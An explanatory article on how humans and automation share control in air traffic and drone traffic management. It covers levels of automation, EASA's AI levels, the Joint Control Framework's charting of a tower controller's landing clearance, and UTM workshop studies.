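# How humans and AI agents share control over time: models and notations for dividing perception, decisions and action

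## What is divided when people and machines share control

Shared control means that a person and a machine both help control one system, either at the same time or in turns. An airline pilot shares control of an aircraft with the autopilot. An air traffic controller and software that predicts flight paths share the work of keeping aircraft apart. Most research on shared control comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Its models include scales of how much work a machine does, diagrams of who did what and when, and mathematical methods for working out who should do what.

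People and machines that share control divide a set of recurring jobs: noticing what is happening, choosing what to do about it and carrying out the choice. Someone must also hold authority, the right to make decisions that the others must follow. The party doing a job may not be the one with authority over it. For example, a controller who delegates a task to an assistant keeps the right to take it back.

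### A loop that does not wait

Control is a loop of perceiving, deciding and acting. Suppose two airliners are flying toward each other at the same altitude. An air traffic controller sees their symbols and altitude labels on a radar display, decides that one of them should climb, and radios the instruction. The controller then starts the loop again by checking the display, because the pilot may have misheard or the aircraft may climb more slowly than expected.

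Meanwhile, the aircraft approach each other at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If they start 60 miles apart and must stay at least 5 miles apart, the controller has 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and other aircraft will take up some of that time. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, call air traffic a process that is "not self-paced". Controllers have to keep up with the traffic and also arrange it so that their own work stays manageable.

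When a traffic controller stops to work out what the software is doing, the traffic keeps moving without a decision, whereas someone writing a report would lose only time. Lundberg and colleagues therefore count a digital assistant's activity as a further process, alongside the traffic and the controller's own work, that can be a help or a hazard.

### Sectors, clearances and separation

Air traffic services divide airspace into sectors with defined borders and put one controller or a small team in charge of each. When an aircraft crosses a border, responsibility for it passes to whoever is in charge of the next sector. This is a transfer of control, the moment when a decision or task moves from one party to another, and here both parties are human.

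Controllers act mainly through clearances, which permit an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, for example to climb to a given altitude or fly straight to a given point. The pilot, or the autopilot on the pilot's instructions, flies the aircraft, so the controller's loop runs on top of a faster one in the cockpit.

The main purpose of all this is to keep aircraft separated. An aircraft is en route when it is between the airspace around its departure airport and the airspace around its destination. Two en route aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They are in conflict if they are closer than both minimums, or are predicted to be.

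One controller handles about 7 to 15 aircraft this way. The separation distances limit how many aircraft fit into a piece of sky, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) points out that controllers' capacity to monitor traffic is the tighter limit in practice. The paper cites a projection that traffic will grow by 2% a year. Sweden, where Lundberg and colleagues work, also expects a staff shortage.

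Drones strain the method much more than that. If each controller handled 7 to 15 aircraft, a thousand drones over a city would need 67 to 143 controllers at the same time. The separation distances are also too large. A circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles covers about 270 square kilometres, which is more than many cities, and European rules keep most ordinary drone flights below 120 metres, so there is no room to stack two drones 1,000 feet (305 metres) apart. Drones also have no pilot on board to answer the radio. Drone traffic management (UTM) is the set of services that authorise, separate and monitor many drones in shared airspace. It has to automate most of the work on individual vehicles, and it is still an open question which work that leaves for people.

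### Sharing, trading and changing the division

A driver who feels a lane-keeping system nudge the steering wheel is steering together with it. A pilot who engages the autopilot and later takes over again is instead trading control, the form of shared control in which only one party is in charge at a time.

Whether control appears to be shared simultaneously or traded can depend on how closely one looks. The March 2024 issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning gives the example of a pilot and an AI system bringing an aircraft down together. The system manages speed, including throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages trim and attitude (the angle at which the aircraft sits in the air). Both control the descent at the same time, but they can trade the tasks within it. Under EASA's rule, either party may hold a task, but never both at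 once, and the task can change hands later.

EASA describes such changes with two terms. An *allocation scheme* is the whole range of tasks that could go to either party, and an *allocation pattern* is who has which task at a particular time. For example, a system for managing altitude might control speed, flaps, thrust and attitude during the initial climb, but only speed during cruise. The pattern changes between the two phases while the scheme stays the same.

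In adaptive automation, the machine changes how work is divided between it and the person. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) describes this as assigning functions to human and machine in real time to manage workload and get the best performance. In adaptable automation, the person changes the division. For example, an adaptive assistant might take over an air traffic controller's routine calls to the neighbouring sector once its estimate of the controller's workload passes a threshold, while an adaptable one would wait for the controller to hand them over. The adaptive assistant may take or return work when the controller does not expect it, and the adaptable one gives the controller one more thing to decide, probably at the busiest time.

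### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known way to describe a division of work is a scale of levels of automation (LOA), running from no machine involvement to complete machine control. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the original in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, in roughly these terms:

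1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
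10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The numbered levels don't all describe the same thing. Up to level 6, they differ in who selects an action and whose permission it needs. From level 7 to level 9, the computer always acts on its own, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale also assumes that there is one decision to rate, and it barely covers the perception that comes before that decision.

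The 2000 paper dealt with that gap by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have a different level of automation, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number.

A conflict-warning tool shows the difference. Swedish en-route controllers already use a conflict probe to check whether a route would bring an aircraft too close to others. For one direct route, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that the check takes the controller about 10 seconds. A typical tool of this kind would rate as follows.

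- **Acquiring information: high.** Radar positions and flight plans flow in automatically. The tool can still miss things. If a controller clears an aircraft to turn and does not enter the turn into the system, the tool goes on predicting the old route.
- **Analysing information: high.** The tool projects the flight paths forward, compares the distances between them with the required separation and marks any pair that would come too close. The controller judges whether to believe it.
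- **Choosing an action: none.** The tool marks the problem and proposes no solution.
- **Carrying it out: none.** The controller speaks to the pilot.

This tool would be at level 1 on the ten-level scale because it gives no help with choosing, but that rating doesn't reflect how much of the looking ahead it has taken over. The four-stage profile does, and it also shows what an upgrade would change. If the tool proposed a turn, the choosing stage would rise to level 4. If it then sent the turn to the aircraft by data link unless the controller vetoed it within 20 seconds, choosing and carrying out would both be at level 6, and the first two stages would stay the same.

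### EASA's AI levels

EASA based its own classification on the four stages and added authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The classification has six levels in the March 2024 issue.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the human user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports acquiring and analysing information | Full | Predicting or organising what the user sees |
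| 1B | Supports choosing an action | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm or amend |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Landing automatically while the pilot can still break off the approach |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that renegotiates who does what |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | A drone fleet whose operator ends one flight after an alert |
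| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable | No human takes part in the operation |

EASA calls 2A *cooperation* and 2B *collaboration*. In cooperation, the system helps the user achieve their own goal, using a division of tasks that the designers fixed beforehand. In collaboration, the user and the system share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and can reassign tasks as they work.

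The basic conflict probe would be 1A, and the version that proposes a turn would be 1B. The version with a veto would most likely be 2A, because the controller can check every decision and stop every action. These levels apply only to tools that contain machine learning, so a probe that uses conventionally programmed geometry gets no AI level under the 2024 issue, however much of the controller's work it does.

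EASA levels also differ from the older scales in that they are static. A system that qualifies for several levels takes the highest and keeps it even while it only displays information. EASA notes that automation levels can change during operation but its AI levels do not. The AI levels are meant to determine how much evidence of trustworthiness a developer must supply.

The scheme has since changed. The 2023 roadmap, as reproduced in *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024), separated 3A from 3B by whether a human could override the system, whereas the 2024 issue separates them by whether a human is present at all. In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds guidance for Level 3 and for other techniques such as symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit knowledge. The paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities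 in September gives only four broad levels, including an additional Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Proposed Issue 03 keeps the sub-levels 1A to 3B and allows "delegated oversight" at Level 3, in which an independent technical system takes the place of the human monitor.

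None of these levels is binding yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025. These rules cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal is to adapt the general requirements to individual fields of aviation.

### What a level leaves out

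The main objection to all such scales is that a level describes how much is automated, but not what kind of work the machine does, when it does it, or how it and the person interact. For example, two conflict tools might each suggest one solution, one eight minutes ahead in a corner of the display and the other two minutes ahead in a window that covers part of the traffic. Both are at level 4, although controllers would find them very different to work with.

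Lundberg and colleagues handle this by describing the amount of work as one of three things, alongside the kind of cognitive work and the character of the interaction between human and machine. They divide the kind of cognitive work into six levels, from physical objects up to the framing of the whole situation.

After two decades of realistic simulator studies in process control, Jamieson and Skraaning go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and doubt that the levels form an order at all. Their best evidence comes from airlines. Several operators began with policies that defined cockpit automation as a rigid ladder of levels. A working group reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2013 that these operators had dropped the ladder after experience with it, because pilots switch the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight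 management system on and off separately. The operators instead let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Four features that can each be on or off give 16 combinations, and the scale doesn't establish whether, for example, an aircraft with only its autopilot engaged is more automated than one with only its autothrottle engaged.

Their other case is weaker because it comes from one room of engineers. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, and nobody did. Still, these engineers had a drilling system to build, so they were the people a design aid should help. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same problem when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate agents or with one that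 represents them all, and whether an agent should communicate with one crew member or the whole crew. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation.

Some critics keep the idea of a scale but change what it measures. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams*, call the usual levels technology-centric and rank systems by the input they need from the operator, from direct control to assigning a whole mission. Drogoul and Palanque rank seven relationships. The human starts as the creator of an object, then becomes the user of a tool, the supervisor of an assistant and an equal partner. The roles then reverse, step by step, until the human is the object. This ranking reflects something about interaction, since partners can delegate to each other but a tool cannot delegate to its user. It is still a single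 scale, so the airlines' difficulty would recur for any system that is a tool in one function and a partner in another.

The objection also applies beyond the published scales. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy and several related approaches depend on the idea of levels to divide tasks between people and machines. If the levels are poorly defined, switching between them at the right moment has limited benefit.

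David Kaber, a human factors researcher then at North Carolina State University, has defended the scales. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists the complaints he took up, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and that they address the wrong design question. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argues that levels are handy, that they are the best thing human factors has to offer designers, and that nobody should discard them before there is a replacement. He wants finer-grained levels and better data. He also points to the car industry, where the engineering body SAE adopted a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5.

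Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of an alternative does not make a faulty concept valid. They add that SAE's scale is tidy partly because it leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in driving. They accept that levels may predict human performance in simple laboratory tasks, but the experimental evidence from complex professional work is much weaker.

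Both sides have a point, because they want a scale for different purposes. Levels have not proved very reliable for predicting how well people will work with a given system, but they are more useful as labels. A regulator deciding how much evidence to demand from hundreds of different products needs a coarse, consistent way to sort them, and EASA's levels provide one whether or not they forecast a controller's workload. The same labels are of little use for finding out what happened between a controller and an assistant during a particular minute.

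### Describing a division and computing one

As one repair, Jamieson and Skraaning consider using several scales at once, by stage or by function, and letting the ratings change with circumstances. They worry that the result would describe unique situations and no longer offer designers general predictions. Some models, such as the Joint Control Framework from Linköping University in Sweden, are meant only to describe particular situations closely. An analyst uses the framework to lay out an episode along a timeline, marking when information could arrive, when someone made a choice and when someone acted on the process. The resulting timeline shows how people and machines divided the work, but not how they should have divided it.

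Other models compute a recommended division from numerical inputs. For the conflict-warning tool, the inputs might be the probability that a predicted conflict is real, the time a controller needs to solve it, the harm from a late warning and the harm from a needless interruption. The output would be when the tool should warn, or which party should deal with the conflict.

These two kinds of model fail in different ways, so they need different tests. A description is unreliable if two analysts chart the same episode differently, and incomplete if it omits whatever made the episode go wrong. A computed recommendation can be consistent and still be bad advice, so testing it means following it and comparing the results with those of another rule. The recommendation also depends on numbers that somebody has to supply. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning by the researcher Harold Price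 that methods for allocating functions between people and machines needed large quantities of data on human performance, calibrated to each new design, and that such data "probably never will" exist. The warning applies most strongly to attempts to allocate all the work in a complex system. A model of one narrow task, such as when an operator should next check a drone's position, needs far fewer numbers, and an experimenter may be able to measure them.

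## A tower controller clears an aircraft to land

*A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated…* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) demonstrates the Joint Control Framework (JCF) by charting a routine job in a control tower simulator. A controller finds an arriving aircraft on the radar display, checks the wind, looks along the runway and clears the aircraft to land. Tower controllers are responsible for the runway and the traffic closest to the airport. Unlike en-route controllers, they can see much of that traffic through the window.

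The episode involves very little automation. The radar display supplies positions and call signs, and the controller does the rest. The episode is therefore a useful baseline for identifying which parts of the work a new tool would take over.

### Two ways of being in control

The framework merges two traditions within cognitive systems engineering, a field that began in the 1980s and studies people and machines as a single working system.

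Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described control in terms of the structure of the system in which a process takes place. His abstraction hierarchy usually has five levels, from physical objects up to the purpose of the whole system. At an airport, the runway lights are physical objects. Their physical function is to mark the edges of the runway, which serves the generalised function of guiding aircraft on the ground. The next level contains abstract functions, such as the balance between safety and capacity, and the top level is the functional purpose, which is safe and orderly traffic. If a row of lights fails, an analyst can follow the links upward to find what else the failure affects.

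Researchers in Rasmussen's tradition pair the hierarchy with a decision ladder. A worker climbs one side while working out what is wrong, then descends the other while turning an aim into a task and the task into steps. Experienced workers often cut across, going straight from recognising a situation they only partly understand to a procedure they know.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods started from what the person in control does. Their extended control model has four kinds of activity, which can all go on at once. For example, when a cyclist is overtaking another and the road turns slippery, keeping the bicycle on its line is *tracking*. Realising that the tyres may lose grip before the bicycle is fast enough to pass, and settling for a lower speed, is *regulating*. Checking whether the plan to overtake still makes sense is *monitoring*. Setting the overall aim, such as arriving on time,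 is *targeting*.

An analyst with two separate models has to decide at the outset whether a structure keeps the process within bounds or a person does so from moment to moment. Much real work combines the two. Lundberg and Johansson compare it to taking a canoe down rapids, where the river carries the canoe but the paddler still has to steer. Similarly, the runway and the approach path largely fix where an arriving aircraft will go, but the tower controller has to judge when it may land.

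The models were also easier to merge than their different philosophies suggest. Both rely on perception, decision and action, and their levels nearly line up. Tracking corresponds to physical objects, regulating to physical function, and monitoring to generalised function. Targeting covers both of Rasmussen's top two levels, so the merged framework tentatively splits it in two.

Neither model had a way to draw how an episode unfolds over time or a level for recognising what kind of situation is occurring. That level came from research on situation awareness (a person's up-to-date grasp of what is going on) and sensemaking (the work of figuring out a situation that is still unclear).

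### Six levels of what someone controls

The resulting six levels of autonomy in cognitive control (LACC) describe what a person or machine is controlling. They differ from levels of automation because a person or a machine can work at any of them. A lane-keeping system and a system that can adapt to an unfamiliar situation might both run without human help, but at very different cognitive levels.

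| Level | What it covers | Example in the tower |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | This aircraft is an arrival that is ready to land |
| 5. Effects | What the system or activity is for | Getting the flight safely onto the ground |
| 4. Values | Priorities, trade-offs and calculated measures | Putting safety before efficiency when a departure is waiting for a gap between arrivals |
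| 3. Generic | Plans and functions that people can reuse in similar situations | The standard procedure for a landing |
| 2. Implementations | A plan or function fitted to particular resources and circumstances | Whether this runway is free for this aircraft now |
| 1. Physical | Objects, their properties and physical actions | The aircraft's position, the wind speed, a vehicle on the runway, words spoken over the radio |

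The bottom two levels concern how the work gets done, the middle two what the system does, and the top two why.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is probably the hardest to apply. Anything that someone could settle before the work begins is generic and belongs on level 3, such as the landing procedure, which is the same whichever aircraft arrives. Whether the runway is free depends on what is on it at that moment, so it belongs on level 2.

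Level 6 is the most abstract, because a frame determines which facts matter. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a fire, which people might see as something to put out, leave alone as natural, or run away from. In a tower, a controller might see a vehicle on the runway as an inspection that is about to finish or as an intrusion. The vehicle's position on level 1 is the same in both cases, but the goals and procedures that follow differ.

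The framework keeps Rasmussen's structures and Hollnagel and Woods's activities on one scale by including both what people have and what they do at each level. On level 3, for example, an analyst could place the function of guiding aircraft on the ground or the procedure a controller follows.

### Points, joints and the event horizon

An event's level determines its vertical position in the chart. There are three kinds of events. At a *perception point*, the operator can receive information about the process; at a *decision point*, choose what to do; and at an *action point*, affect the process.

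These definitions deliberately include opportunities, so a chart can show what people did, what a procedure requires of them or what they could have done. For example, a wind display offers a perception point even if the controller never looks at it, which would matter in an investigation of why an aircraft landed in too strong a crosswind.

The operator often has little control over when decision points occur. If two aircraft need the same runway, one has to wait until the other is out of the way, and when the controller can act depends on how long that takes. In slower organisations, a decision point may be a meeting on a fixed date.

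The *event horizon* is the look-ahead time for events that are already in motion. It combines the operator's plans, the way the process is developing and whatever is visible ahead. An airliner 4 nautical miles from the runway and flying at 140 knots will reach it in about 1 minute and 43 seconds. The controller's remaining checks, the radio call and the pilot's response all have to fit into that time. An experienced controller can fill in much of the horizon by recognising a familiar situation and knowing what normally happens next.

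A *joint* is a place and time where human and machine control meet, such as when the controller looks at the radar display. Lundberg and Johansson also apply the word to contact between people, so the radio call to the pilot is a joint too.

To place a joint on a level, the analyst considers what the interface represents or controls. If a lever sets how the automation balances two goals, the action point is on level 4, even though the lever is a physical object. If it sets the speed of one vehicle, the action point is on level 1. An operator might still use that speed lever to balance the goals, in which case the decision is on level 4 and the action is on level 1. The chart would show this mismatch.

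### Charting the clearance

An analysis has three steps, although the analyst will usually go back and revise the earlier ones.

The analyst first maps the processes and the parties that control them, and chooses whose work to follow. The main process here is the aircraft's approach, which the pilot controls directly and the controller influences by radio. The controller's own work is another process. With two arrivals, the analyst would map two approaches, and the controller would try to combine them into one plan. Combining processes in this way is a large part of how one person can manage a busy situation.

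The map should also include disturbances. An operator can act on a disturbance itself or deal with its effects. If a vehicle strays onto the runway, for example, the controller can tell its driver to leave, or can deal with the effect on the landing by telling the pilot to break off the approach.

Next, the analyst works out on which levels the human and the machine meet, or should meet in a system that is still being designed. This is also the time to note the limits of the automation. A program with a script for one particular movement works on level 2. One with a general script that it can adapt to different circumstances works on level 3. Even when a system can act alone, people may want to step in on any level:

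- on level 6, by telling it that a flight is an emergency transport
- on level 5, by changing its goals
- on level 4, by changing its priorities
- on level 3, by changing the types of plan it uses
- on level 2, by adjusting how it carries them out
- on level 1, by giving it more or fewer resources

The last step is to draw the Score, a diagram with one horizontal line for each level and time running from left to right. The following table lists the points for the landing clearance, with the several perception points along the runway in step C's scan combined into one.

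| No. | Step | What the controller does | Point | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Radar check | Reads the aircraft's position and call sign | Perception | 1 |
| 2 | A. Radar check | Recognises that the aircraft is ready to land | Decision | 6 |
| 3 | B. Wind check | Reads the wind | Perception | 1 |
| 4 | B. Wind check | Judges whether it fits the plan for the landing | Decision | 3 |
| 5 | B. Wind check | Tells the pilot the wind | Action | 1 |
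| 6 | C. Runway scan | Takes up the question of whether the runway is clear | Decision | 2 |
| 7 | C. Runway scan | Looks along the runway | Perception | 1 |
| 8 | C. Runway scan | Concludes that the aircraft is clear to land | Decision | 6 |
| 9 | C. Runway scan | Gives the pilot permission to land | Action | 3 |
| 10 | C. Runway scan | Names the runway that is clear | Action | 1 |

Points 9 and 10 are parts of the same radio message. The permission moves the landing procedure on to its next stage, which puts it on level 3, while the name of the runway identifies a physical object. With P for perception, D for decision and A for action, the Score looks like this:

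| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | | D | | | | | | D | | |
| 5. Effects | | | | | | | | | | |
| 4. Values | | | | | | | | | | |
| 3. Generic | | | | D | | | | | A | |
| 2. Implementations | | | | | | D | | | | |
| 1. Physical | P | | P | | A | | P | | | A |

### Reading the Score

Every perception point is on the bottom line, and every decision point is above it. The simulator gives the controller raw data about objects, and the controller has to work out what the data mean. Levels 4 and 5 are empty, probably because the landing is routine. If a departure were waiting for the same runway, the controller might have to weigh its delay against the safety margin, and that decision would appear on level 4.

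The three steps differ in structure. Step A is an example of framing, in which the controller recognises the whole situation from a few details about an object. That recognition most likely also brings the procedure to mind, so the controller moves on to the wind check.

Step B is feedback control. The controller reads the wind first and then decides whether the landing can go ahead as planned. In step C the decision point comes before the perception points, which is a sign of feed-forward control. The controller already expects the aircraft to land, knows that this requires a clear runway and looks for evidence that the runway is clear. Feed-forward control lets an operator act before the traffic situation develops, but it depends on a good projection. An operator who checks only what the plan calls for may overlook something unexpected.

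The vertical gaps in the Score show what the operator's own competence has to cover. In step C, the controller scans for objects on the runway and reasons upward to judge that it is clear. If the tower had a tool that detected objects with sensors and displayed "clear" when it found none, the perception point would move up to level 2, next to the decision, and the controller would no longer have to infer the answer from a scan.

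Designers sometimes describe this ideal as giving people the right information at the right time. Lundberg and Johansson doubt that any system can always do this, because its designers would have to predict perfectly what information each moment will require. An unexpected object on the runway, an equipment failure or a sudden change in the weather can change what the controller needs to know.

A controller who doubted the tool's report of "clear" would also have to reason in the other direction, going down to level 1 to find out which objects the sensors had detected. If these included a bird and a patch of standing water, the controller would then need to know why the tool had disregarded them. In general, operators need to see both the information on each level and how it leads to the information on the next. The framework's other worked example, in which an operator supervises drone traffic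 over a city, raises the same problem with a map of congestion.

Another mismatch occurs when automation presents information at a high level but the operator has to act at a low one. For example, a display might show the airport's total delay, which the controller can reduce only by instructing individual aircraft. The controller would then have to choose a procedure (level 3), fit it to the current traffic (level 2) and speak to particular pilots (level 1), while estimating the effect on total delay (level 4).

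The lines rank how abstract the work is, so the size of a gap does not show how difficult a step is. In step A the controller easily goes from level 1 to level 6 in one move because the situation is familiar. Working out whether a distant object is really on the runway spans only one level but could take longer. An analyst needs other evidence to judge difficulty.

Time pressure is easier to identify, provided the analyst has a timed recording. If two aircraft approached close together, each would have its own set of points, and the controller would have to divide attention between any that fell within the same few seconds.

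Lundberg and Johansson generalise from their two episodes to six recurring patterns. Framing, manual feedback control and manual feed-forward control all appear in the landing clearance. The other three involve more automation: automation that suggests plans, automation that carries out plans under human supervision, and a mismatch between high-level information and low-level action. They hope such patterns will let designers carry solutions from one field of work to another, but two short episodes are a small basis for a general catalogue.

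### When the machine checks the controller

So far the controller has done the monitoring, but there is some reason to have software monitor the controller too. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, cite a training scenario in which attention to one process distracted a controller from an unwanted development on the runway.

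The software might start from eye-tracking data, which would show the order in which the controller looked at things. Inferring the controller's task from that order is unreliable, because a look along the runway could be part of clearing a landing, clearing a take-off or letting a vehicle cross, and controllers do not always make their checks in the same order.

The landing clearance is a better starting point, because it reveals what the controller expects to happen. From there, the software could proceed as follows:

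1. It registers the clearance and predicts that a landing will follow, on level 3.
2. It infers that the controller should already have checked the runway, on level 2.
3. It searches the earlier eye-tracking data for that check and for the objects the controller looked at, on level 1.
4. It compares those objects with the ones its own sensors have detected.
5. It goes on monitoring the objects for as long as the clearance is relevant.

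If the sensors detected a vehicle that the controller never looked at, the software would have a specific reason to raise an alarm. This proposal follows from the notation, but an eye tracker only records where someone's eyes are pointing, and people can look straight at an object without noticing it. The software might therefore count the runway check as complete when the controller had missed the vehicle.

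In this arrangement, the machine supervises and the human is part of what it supervises. The framework allows for such reversals by calling the controlling party the *subject* and the controlled party the *object*, whichever is human. An analyst can reassign the roles at each joint. The same software could be an object while the controller adjusts its settings and a subject a minute later, when it alerts the controller to a missed check.

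A more forceful example is the cockpit warning "pull up", which sounds when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground. Lundberg and Johansson argue that the pilot has no real alternative to obeying, which makes the warning system the subject and the pilot the object. This reverses who chooses the action, but the pilot still carries it out.

The terms "subject" and "object" don't capture differences in authority. The ground warning is a command that the pilot has to follow, while an alert about a missed runway check could be advice that the controller is free to dismiss. Both reverse the usual roles, but only the command takes a decision away from the human. An analyst who wants to track this difference has to record authority separately.

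### Tests of the notation

Lundberg and Johansson acknowledged that they had not taken the framework through a complete design cycle. They had also not measured how difficult or time-consuming it was compared with other methods. They thought people could analyse short episodes by hand but might need software for longer ones or those with many simultaneous processes.

That software now exists in some form. Linköping University's *Human-AI/Automation Joint Control* page describes the Joint Control Framework Editor as a tool under development for analysing how people and automation interact over time. In their work on a digital assistant for en-route controllers, Lundberg and colleagues recorded a workshop, transcribed the audio automatically and imported the transcript and video into the editor for qualitative analysis. This does not show that the editor saves time or makes the results more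 consistent.

Most of the later applications come from the framework's creators and their collaborators. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, uses cognitive levels to design a way for automation to consult a person when it can no longer manage alone. In the 2024 study by Lundberg and colleagues, air, sea and rail traffic operators helped to model difficult situations with a simplified version of the framework. This suggests that practitioners can work with the notation, but also that the full version was more than the task required.

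In a 2026 article, Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou combined the six cognitive levels with levels of automation in a two-dimensional matrix. They used it in online workshops to assess six concepts for digital assistants in aviation, analysing one key scenario for each. Most of the concepts spanned several levels of automation, and the cognitive levels helped to show where the human and the AI each did their main work. The three researchers conclude that the matrix shows what is being controlled as well as who is in control. The study supports the six levels as a vocabulary for comparing designs, but it is less informative about the Score, since the matrix has no time axis.

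Nobody appears to have published a figure for how closely two analysts agree when they chart the same episode separately. The landing clearance suggests that they would disagree about decision points. Perception and action points leave traces, such as eye movements and radio messages, but decision points usually don't, so the analyst has to infer both that a decision took place and what it was about. The published analysis puts point 8, the conclusion that the aircraft is clear to land, on level 6 because it concerns what is going on. Another analyst could reasonably put it on level 2 because it depends on whether this runway is free for this aircraft.

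Suppose the second analyst did that, and also moved point 2 from level 6 to level 3 because they judged that the aircraft had only reached the next stage of a standard plan. The analysts would still agree on 8 of the 10 points, or 80%. Some of that agreement would be luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. Chance agreement for these two charts is 33%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.70.

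That figure would hide the analysts' disagreement about decisions, although many researchers would accept it. The analysts would agree on all six perception and action points but on only two of the four decision points. A proper test should therefore report agreement separately for each kind of point. It should also check whether the analysts identified the same points, which this example assumes.

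The 2020 paper contains some small errors. It abbreviates level 1 in several ways. Its commentary on the clearance places the direct view of the process in the wind check, but the controller looks along the runway in the next step. An appendix also swaps the "what" and "how" labels of the lower four levels. These errors don't change the argument, but they could easily mislead someone learning the notation from the paper. Lundberg and colleagues also now call level 5 "goals" instead of "effects".

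A doctoral project at Linköping may supply better data. In *Pace*, Söderholm plans to use the framework to produce a machine-readable, timed record of the decisions and actions of both operators and autonomous systems. Working with the shipbuilder Saab Kockums, the project has collected eye-tracking data, control inputs and radio conversations from people supervising autonomous vessels. Researchers could check many perception and action points against such recordings instead of relying only on an analyst's judgment. They would probably still have to ask the operators about the decision points.

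## Planning drone traffic over a city

Lundberg and Johansson charted a second episode, from a prototype for managing heavy drone traffic over a city, to show what the Score looks like when control is mostly automated. The operator watches a heat map of congestion and sets a maximum level. The system keeps congestion within that limit by refusing some drones permission to take off, and the operator can see on the map whether congestion falls. The same design would work with a noise map.

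The operator sees the congestion, decides how much is acceptable and sets the limit. These points all lie on level 4 (values), so the operator has no gap between levels to bridge.

If the operator starts checking the system's refusals and overruling them one by one, each flight adds its own perception, decision and action points, and the overruling takes place on level 1 (physical). If the system refused 40 flights and the operator needed 10 seconds for each, checking them all would take 6 minutes and 40 seconds, and new requests would arrive in the meantime. Every flight the operator lets through also adds to congestion, so the designers would have to decide whether the system may refuse a different flight to stay within the limit.

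Both ways of working are based on the assumptions that congestion is what needs to be controlled and that refusing take-offs is the way to control it. Someone has to make such choices before an operator starts work.

### The Computer in Brussels

In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021) explored these choices with people from air traffic control. The study was part of UTM City, a project with the Swedish air navigation service provider LFV.

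The first workshop had four participants. Three worked with air traffic control, and two of these also managed airports. The fourth worked with incident management and airport equipment, and flew drones as a hobby. They tried out a drone traffic simulator by setting up geofences (virtual boundaries that drones may not cross), watched how the traffic responded and discussed what could go wrong. The researchers found 19 potential problem situations in the recordings and sorted them into four themes:

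- regular traffic, such as arriving aircraft, drone taxis and delivery drones
- disturbances, such as noise, weather, solar flares and rogue drones
- scheduled events, such as a football match
- unscheduled events, such as a fire or a police operation

The participants kept mentioning "the Computer in Brussels", their name for a central automated system that they can't control and whose instructions they simply follow. The researchers used the same name for the system they were designing, as a reminder that it might become like that.

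The UTM City simulator treats delivery services, drones and control authorities as separate parties that have to negotiate. Once someone defines a service, such as parcel delivery from a hub, the simulator generates a random stream of drones that plan their flights, request authorisation, take off, fly and land. A traffic manager can add, move or remove geofences and change flight levels. After each change, the services have to renegotiate their active flight plans. Drones that come close to each other perform a simple avoidance manoeuvre. The simulator also predicts these encounters from the drones' positions and speeds, marks them on a 3D map and can fast-forward to show how traffic will build up.

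The researchers developed five scenarios from the workshop material and chose one about day-to-day operations for closer study. It follows Sam, a fictional controller, through an afternoon and evening. An ambulance helicopter approaches the hospital, so Sam sets up a temporary geofence and sends drones around it, clockwise on the bottom layer and anticlockwise on the top one. Later, drones from two neighbouring delivery hubs keep having to avoid each other, so Sam separates the two services. For the evening's football match, Sam closes the air above the stadium to everyone except the television company's drones.

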